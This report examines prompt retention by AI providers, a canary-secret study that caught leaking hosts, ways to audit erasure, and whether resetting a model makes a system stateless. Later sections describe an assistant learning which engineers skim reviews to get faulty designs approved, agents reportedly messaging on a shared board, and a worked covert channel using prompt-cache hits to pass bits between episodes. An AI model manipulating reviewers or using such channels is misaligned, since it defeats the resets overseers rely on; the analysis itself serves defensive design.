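OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. It still had to keep the records it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from accounts the news publishers had identified. In January 2026, Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

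The 30-day limit applied only to what OpenAI kept by choice, and its rules still allow longer retention when the law requires it. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no logs of their answers to preserve. A service that never logs answers therefore gives anyone worried about future lawsuits much better protection than one that promises to erase its logs.

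### Two million baited prompts

From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested how far prompts travel by sending about two million of them to AI services. HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, led the team. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each secret went into a single request to a single provider, so if anyone used one, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

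On November 19, Dragos reported signs of break-ins at three or more companies that host models. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the hosts knew until Dragos contacted them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). In the worst break-in, attackers stole about 200 keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours, looked for stored files and passwords, and attempted to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense.

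The hosting company had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying prompts where they entered the company's systems. If he is right, a no-retention setting could have worked as intended and still given no protection, because the attackers copied the prompts before the provider had anything to delete. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the remark that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

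Dragos also found companies reading prompts without breaking into anything. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes resellers on a marketplace for model access who could view and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging. To trace this, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and recorded which routes led to someone using the secrets.

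The clearest failure of a privacy setting involved a Chinese AI laboratory, whose systems opened the planted web addresses for more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October. They did so for about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent through US hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models set off the same visits. Moore's explanation is that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop", meaning the first company to receive the prompt.

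OpenRouter, the gateway where Fahey had found customers sharing caches, responded on November 22. It removed three hosting companies, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses that requests go to) until they pass new checks, and notified customers who might be affected. It says nobody broke into its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, and that the three companies' own disclosures are not known to be connected with the removals. The identification is therefore uncertain, but the disclosures, as ENTER.CO summarizes them, describe three very different failures:

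- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that handled requests on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8.
- At Novita, a routing mistake sent some customers' requests to the model maker MiniMax between May 28 and November 11.

### What a planted secret can and can't show

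If someone uses a secret planted in a prompt, the prompt has certainly leaked, but it is harder to tell who leaked it. A request may pass through several companies. Dragos mapped roughly 2,000 routes from error messages and image downloads, and hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify. A visit from a Chinese address doesn't identify the visitor either.

A visit to a planted link within seconds may come from a program that checks links automatically, so it doesn't prove that anybody kept the prompt. A late visit is better evidence of retention. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it. Somebody must have had a copy until then, but it could have been the provider, a reseller or a thief. Cybernews reports that another planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in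 China.

If nobody uses a secret, the tester learns much less. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes would put 1,000 on each. If nobody used any of the secrets in one route's 1,000 prompts, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of prompts on that route lead to a detectable use. But the provider could still have all 1,000 prompts in a log that nobody has opened.

A dishonest provider might also recognize the bait. In *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror*, obsecurus makes this argument about companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model. A provider that can spot a test can handle the tester's requests properly and everyone else's differently. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hide identifiers in realistic documents, which should be harder to spot than a fake password. They designed the files to track documents that reach AI services, but a firm could use the same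 idea to test a provider.

### Why erasure is so hard to prove

Suppose two providers run identical services, except that one also copies every prompt to a disk that it never reads. Both would send the same replies, at the same speed and price, to any series of requests, so no test based on replies alone can tell them apart.

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to check that a small device has erased its memory. The checker sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, then asks for it back. A device with one megabyte of memory can return one megabyte of random data only if it has overwritten everything else. This doesn't work for a cloud provider, which can always add another disk.

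The practical methods can therefore catch broken promises more easily than they can confirm kept ones.

| Method | What it could prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing audit | A cached prompt is still in use after its promised lifetime | Logs, backups, and cached data the server no longer looks up |
| Planted markers | Somebody had the text and used it, sometimes weeks later | Copies that nobody has used |
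| Contractual audit | The systems the auditor examined follow the retention rules | Systems the auditor didn't see, and changes made afterwards |
| Attested hardware | Approved software handled the prompt | Bugs in that software, and attacks on the hardware |

A timing audit of erasure would work like the audits of cache sharing, but with a wait added. The tester would cache a long random text on Anthropic's five-minute setting, wait ten minutes and send it again. A faster reply, or a count of cached tokens above zero, would mean that the provider had kept the entry past its stated lifetime. Each measurement needs a new text, as in those audits. On OpenAI's service, a cache hit after the requested time wouldn't prove a breach, because that time is only a minimum.

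Auditors working under a contract can inspect things customers can't, such as storage settings, deletion records and disks. An auditor who checked for saved prompts might have found the samples at Together AI, and one who traced requests might have noticed Novita's routing mistake, which lasted more than five months. The hosts Dragos found compromised didn't know about the break-ins, so asking them would have been of little use. But an auditor sees only some systems for a limited period, and customers have to trust the auditor.

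Attestation moves some of that trust to a chip. When a server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The customer sends a new random number, so that the server can't replay an old reply, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The customer compares the fingerprint with that of a program whose code outsiders have inspected. If they match, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it.

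Attestation is the only one of the four methods that provides evidence that a service won't make certain copies. If the approved program has no code for writing prompts to disk, the customer has good reason to think no log exists. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and says it deletes a user's data after answering the request. Attestation could also have stopped the theft that Moore described, because attackers at the entrance to the provider's systems would have copied only encrypted text.

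Attestation is only as reliable as the inspection of the code and the security of the chip. If the program has a prompt cache, it can confirm that the cache follows its published rules, but attestation doesn't remove the timing leak.

Moore advises companies to run models on their own machines where they can, though this is expensive. Ana's firm could then inspect every disk and restart the server to clear its memory. OpenAI offers some customers a partial version, which combines zero data retention with automated safety checks and requires customers to provide storage they control. The firm could delete anything in that storage itself, but would still have to trust OpenAI not to have kept another copy.

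## Does resetting the model after each episode make the system stateless?

Ana's firm wants to keep a document secret from outsiders. Some AI safety researchers worry instead about what an AI system could learn about the people who use it.

Suppose an engineering company uses an assistant to design pumps. The job takes physics, knowledge of materials and a specification, but a year of requests could also show which engineers check the calculations, who approves designs without much scrutiny on Friday afternoons, and what sort of explanation gets a design accepted. This knowledge doesn't improve the pumps, but it could help a faulty design get approved. Resetting the model after each task may not stop the system from accumulating this knowledge, because a reset discards the model's context but leaves its weights and the stores around it unchanged.

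### Why some designers want a system that knows little about people

The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant set out the general argument in a post called *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean a system's model of what people prefer, how they judge things or how they think. In their main example, engineers use invented data to test an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city, and it returns plausible designs with arguments for them. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has fitted it to the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies only past exam papers, whose marks become a worse and worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

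They also worry that a buggy system with a good psychological model of people could use it to predict people's mistakes or the loopholes people would overlook. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

They don't consider these arguments decisive. It is hard to tell a system what to do without referring to what people want, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. A ban on human models could also rule out a valuable form of oversight, because a system that people supervise closely will tend to learn about its supervisors.

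A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the model's internals to check that it considers nothing outside those subjects. Such a model should be much worse at tricking people, but it could still build another model that considers more than those subjects.

Both proposals are about what a model learns, and neither includes a rule about memory between tasks. Current language models are far from either, since they learn from text that people wrote. Discarding the context after each episode doesn't remove what the weights encode about people in general. At most, it can stop the system from learning about the particular people who use it.

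### What "episodic" means in earlier proposals

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) comes closest to proposing a reset. It suggests compressing an AI system so that it keeps its ability to learn but hardly any facts (MDL stands for "minimum description length"). People then teach the system one subject at a time and control what information it receives. For each new task they can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system, so that information arriving with the tasks "need not be cumulative".

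Resetting the model could work because some facts can't be deduced by reasoning alone. Drexler gives the example that a system that has never seen English can't derive an English dictionary. Similarly, an AI pump designer restored from a checkpoint can't deduce which engineer skips the checks. Drexler concedes that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what else a system could infer once it has samples of everyday knowledge.

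Drexler also describes a looser policy, under which the system keeps finished products in a standard form, such as theorems, digital circuits or mechanical designs. This preserves useful work without the conversation around it. The collection would still reveal something about the users. For example, if a dozen designs for corrosive-slurry pumps have been added since the spring, somebody is probably planning a mine or a chemical plant.

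Other proposals use the word "episodic", which is easily mistaken for "forgetful". They concern oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs that aim to remove an oracle's incentive or ability to manipulate its users. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it instead. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe.

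*Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, says that both designs run for single episodes, get their reward by the end of the episode, and are motivated to do well only in that episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this episodic myopia. It limits what the oracle tries to achieve but not what it remembers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. It learned only from episodes in which nobody saw its answer, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. It could improve only because each of those episodes changed its weights, so its later answers depended on the earlier episodes.

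Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that answers can be safe individually but dangerous together. Suppose designers are confident that no five-bit message can do harm. They could split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that supply five bits each, but the combined ten bits might form a message that neither could have sent alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward each answer before asking for the next. A store that episodes can write to raises the same problem. If 100 episodes each leave five bits in it, the store holds 500 bits, or about 29 tokens, enough for a sentence.

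BoMAI, the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), makes the most use of memory. It is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. The AI shares a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. The AI chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until that reward is settled, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

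BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it uses its entire past to do so. At the start of episode i, it adopts the most probable model of the world:

ν̂ = the ν that maximizes w(ν | h_<i)

Here ν is a candidate model of the world, h_<i is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards before episode i, and w is the probability that BoMAI assigns to the model given that record. If the record were erased after each episode, BoMAI would begin every episode with its initial beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues' proof that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would no longer apply. Their safety argument depends on what BoMAI has reason to do, and allows for BoMAI knowing a great deal about the operator.

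*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform bounded tasks. Restricting the information a service receives limits what it can do. But Drexler also sees advantages in pooling the experience of many deployed systems to train later ones, and in models that predict what people will approve of. Such a service could retain nothing about a customer after a task ends, while its developers used every customer's records to train its successor.

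| Proposal | What it restricts | What can pass between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Garrabrant | What the system knows about people | No rule |
| STEM AI | The subjects it trains on and considers | No rule |
| Drexler's checkpoints | The facts supplied, and what it keeps from tasks | Nothing, or only finished products |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles | The reward, and in one design the list of answers | Whatever the oracle has learned |
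| Cohen and colleagues' BoMAI | The reward, and contact with the outside during an episode | The whole record |
| Drexler's services | The task, and the information each service receives | Pooled experience, through training |

### A test for the whole system

Drexler's checkpoints restore the AI system itself, but a service also has caches and databases around the model. To tell whether the whole service is stateless, we have to test what people and programs can observe from outside. The comparison of Ana's two mornings can be adapted for this.

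Take two histories of earlier episodes. They have the same number of requests, of the same lengths and at the same times, but the content differs. Then run the same new episode after each of them. The system is stateless if everything observable in the new episode has the same distribution in both cases. That includes the text, the moment each token arrives, usage fields such as the count of cached tokens, the bill, and any errors. The size of a failure is

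ε = max |P(A | h, x) − P(A | h′, x)|

where h and h′ are the two histories, x is the input to the new episode, and A is any outcome, such as "the reply starts within 400 milliseconds". The maximum is over all histories, inputs and outcomes, and a stateless system has an ε of zero. Sun and Xiao use the same measure of distance, but they compare what different accounts can observe, and the version here compares episodes.

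Suppose the pump assistant starts its reply within 400 milliseconds in 90% of cases when an earlier episode used the same specification, and in 15% of cases otherwise. Then ε is at least 0.75. Now suppose an engineer once complained about her manager, and the assistant alludes to this in three out of ten later answers, which it would never do otherwise. Then ε is at least 0.3. The second failure is clearly worse, but its number is smaller because ε measures how easily someone can detect the history, not how much the detected fact matters.

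The two histories have the same number of requests, with the same lengths, because almost any service would fail the test otherwise. A rate limiter, for example, returns an error after too many requests. An ordinary rate limiter passes when the number and lengths are fixed, but a filter that blocks an account after a forbidden prompt still fails, because it responds to content.

An operator can run a rough version of the test by mentioning an invented detail in one episode, such as a site called Corran Weir, and a different site with a name of the same length in a control run. The operator then starts new episodes, asks direct and indirect questions, and compares the replies, response times and usage fields between the two runs. If Corran Weir never comes up in 300 new episodes, the true rate at which it comes up is below about 1% with 95% confidence, for that detail and those questions.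 Other details might still come through, so the operator also has to know which stores exist.

| What the service keeps | What a later episode receives from it | Other signs of earlier episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Nothing from earlier episodes | None | Passes, until the next training run |
| Exact prompt cache | Nothing that its prompt doesn't already contain | A faster first token, a count of cached tokens, a lower price | Fails |
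| Retrieval store that the assistant adds to | Notes, summaries, past conversations | Results that newer notes have crowded out | Fails |
| Retrieval store with fixed contents | The same documents every time | None, unless the database caches recent searches | Passes |
| Semantic cache | A complete earlier answer | A very quick reply | Fails |
| Tool-result cache | An earlier result, possibly out of date | A quick result | Fails |
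| Logs that no software reads back | Nothing | None | Passes, until someone trains a model on them |
| Account limits and flags | Nothing | Errors and refusals | Passes if they depend only on the number and length of requests |

### Does an exact prompt cache matter?

The prompt cache is the hardest case to judge, because it fails the test without giving the model any new text. The best argument that it is harmless is that the stored keys and values depend only on the weights and on tokens that the new prompt also contains, so an entry contributes nothing new. In the notation of information theory,

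I(answer ; history | prompt) = 0

which means that for someone who already knows the prompt, learning what happened in earlier episodes gives no help in predicting the answer.

The model also has no direct access to the speed of its own replies. It receives tokens, and these don't include the server's prefill time unless some software writes it into the prompt. If the pump assistant only reads specifications and returns designs, a cached specification saves the company money and gives the model no information about the engineers. That is a strong defence for a designer who wants to stop a model from building up a picture of its users.

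That argument covers only the model's answer, but the test covers everything observable, including response times and cached-token counts. Anyone who sends a request can use these to tell whether its text was already cached. Many AI agents can run code, and some can call the same model service that they run on. Such an agent could send a text, check the cached-token count in the usage field and find out whether an earlier episode had used that text.

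An agent could also use the cache to pass a message to a later episode. Both episodes would need to work out the same list of 128 texts, perhaps by following the same rule, with each text representing one bit. The earlier episode sends only the texts whose bit is 1. The later episode sends all 128 and reads a 1 for each text that came from the cache. An average message would take 64 requests to write and 128 to read. At OpenAI's minimum of 1,024 tokens per cached prompt, that is about 197,000 tokens to pass on 128 bits, roughly the length of an encryption key. The message can be read only once, because reading it puts every text in the cache. The method is very clumsy, and both episodes would have to be trying to communicate. The audits of commercial caches did not look for it, so there is no evidence that any agent has done it.

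The zero in the formula is a slight approximation because of rounding differences like those Gu and colleagues saw with embeddings. Even if one of these differences changes a word, it mostly reveals that a cache hit occurred, which the timing reveals anyway.

Sun and Xiao's theorem that any visible benefit from shared text is a signal also applies when each episode is treated as a separate account. To pass the test exactly, the system can't give later episodes faster or cheaper replies because of text that earlier ones sent. An operator running a single server could in principle still save computing by holding every reply until it would have arrived without the cache hit, though this is hard to build. If the model can't send its own requests and no software gives it times or usage figures, an exact prompt cache barely undermines the purpose of a reset. Otherwise, the operator should treat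 the cache as a small store that later episodes can consult.

### How much a service holds and how much the model can reach

A store that deletes entries after a fixed time settles at a steady size:

amount held = rate of arrival × lifetime

A service that handles a million requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens of new text, processes two billion new tokens a day. At 17 bits per token, enough to index Llama 3.1's vocabulary, that is 34 billion bits, or 4.25 GB.

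| Lifetime | Text held |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | About 89 MB |
| 24 hours | 4.25 GB |
| No expiry | Grows by about 1.55 TB a year |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the cached tensors for 30 minutes of this traffic would take up about 5.5 TB but add no information to the text they were computed from. The amounts in the table assume that every prompt is different. If 1,500 of each prompt's 2,000 tokens are standard instructions, the amount of distinct text falls to about a quarter.

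The amount stored per person is more useful to a designer who worries that the system could build up a picture of individual people. An engineer who sends 40 such requests in an eight-hour day produces 170 kB of text. A 30-minute cache holds the last two or three requests, about 11 kB. A 24-hour cache holds one day. A store without expiry holds more than 200 MB after five years, including every project, complaint and change of mind. The model is reset in the same way in all three cases, but only the store without expiry could be used to trace how someone's habits have changed over the years.

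The model may not be able to read what the service stores. It gets nothing from a log that no tool can open, for example. If each search of a retrieval store copies five 300-token chunks into the prompt, the model receives about 3.2 kB per search. An agent that makes 200 searches in an episode can collect about 640 kB, nearly four days of the engineer's text, and the search selects the passages most relevant to the task. With a prompt cache, 200 yes-or-no tests of whether a text is cached give at most 200 bits (25 bytes), and the agent has to supply the candidate texts itself.

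Even though the model can't reach the log, a thief, an administrator or a court can obtain it, and a developer can train the next model on it. An operator therefore has to limit both how much the service keeps and how much of it any episode can reach.

### What a more thorough reset costs

The most direct change is to give each episode a new random salt or opening string. The conversation can still reuse its own text from one message to the next.

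The cost of using a separate cache salt for each episode depends on how many requests the episode contains. Suppose each prompt opens with a 3,000-token materials handbook, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary price, and reading costs 0.1 times. Over an episode of ten requests, the handbook costs 10 × 0.1 = 1 times its ordinary price if it is already cached, 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times with a salt for each episode, and 10 times without any cache. If every episode is a single request, the salt removes the whole saving, and the operator pays the full price each time, ten times as much as with a shared cache.

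An operator with its own servers could avoid most of this by pinning the handbook in the cache and salting only what follows it. Every episode would then hit the handbook, so the hit would reveal nothing about earlier episodes. This doesn't conflict with Sun and Xiao's theorem, because the saving doesn't come from text that other people sent. The pin has to be permanent, because if the server could evict the handbook when the cache fills up, a hit would again depend on recent traffic. On vLLM, the operator would also have to modify the software to salt only part of a prompt.

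Reference data, such as the handbook, safety standards and parts catalogue that the pump assistant searches, can stay as long as no episode can change it. It will go out of date, so a person has to review and load each update. The review is needed because an update that staff compile from users' questions would carry information from old episodes into new ones.

A ban on write-back, meaning no episode can save anything for later ones, inconveniences users more. An engineer who corrects the assistant on Monday may have to correct the same mistake on Tuesday. She also has to explain again that her team works in metric units and that the customer dislikes cast iron. Drexler's looser policy would reduce this inconvenience by saving approved designs in a standard format, without the discussion that led to them.

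The ban has to cover every place an agent can write, including the official memory, temporary files, shared folders and message queues. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board.

Expiry limits how much a store holds, but entries can still affect later episodes until they expire. An operator using a commercial cache without salts could wait for the entries to expire before starting the next episode on the same subject. On OpenAI's newer models, that could mean waiting a full day, because the 30-minute setting is only a minimum. Few companies would accept that delay, and a salt gets the same result immediately. Expiry is more useful for logs and saved files, where copies can otherwise pile up for years.

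If the pump assistant recommends the wrong alloy, the engineers will need the old prompts to find out why. It is therefore usually better to keep logs for a limited time than to keep none, and to store them on a system that the model and its tools have no credentials to open. Staff then have to investigate faults themselves or use a separate model that never serves users. They also can't train the assistant on the logs without giving up the reset, because training would put the users' text into the weights.

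### What people carry from one episode to the next

Even if an operator adopts all of these measures, an engineer could still copy yesterday's answer into today's prompt. She may have good reason to, if the design isn't finished. An assistant might also encourage this by ending each answer with a summary to include next time. The system would still pass the statelessness test, because the test compares episodes with the same input. The operator would need a separate rule for what users may bring back from earlier episodes.

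Files also carry state across resets. If the assistant edits a shared drawing on Monday and opens it again on Tuesday, the drawing is a store, even if nobody lists it as one. Comments in the file could record who approved a change and what persuaded them.

People can also carry information between episodes in their memory, without pasting anything. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the operator can leave the room between episodes and come back, so one episode can affect the next through the operator and the outside world. Cohen and colleagues suggest using this by having the operator ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, becoming a better judge of later proposals. This wouldn't be possible if the system had to be cut off from its users' memories.

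Kumar and Garrabrant's point about puzzles also applies to a single prompt. A request for a cheaper pump "before the board meets on Thursday" shows that someone is short of money and time. If the model is reset after each episode, it can use this information only until the episode ends, but in a long episode that may be enough to tailor an argument to a tired engineer.

Drexler suggests fixed interfaces that accept tasks only in the technical language of the field. The pump assistant might accept six numbers, such as flow rate, pressure and temperature, each with three significant digits. Together they carry about 60 bits, compared with up to 34,000 bits in 2,000 tokens of free text. An engineer can't paste an old conversation into that form, but she also can't use it to explain that the pump has to fit through a narrow door.
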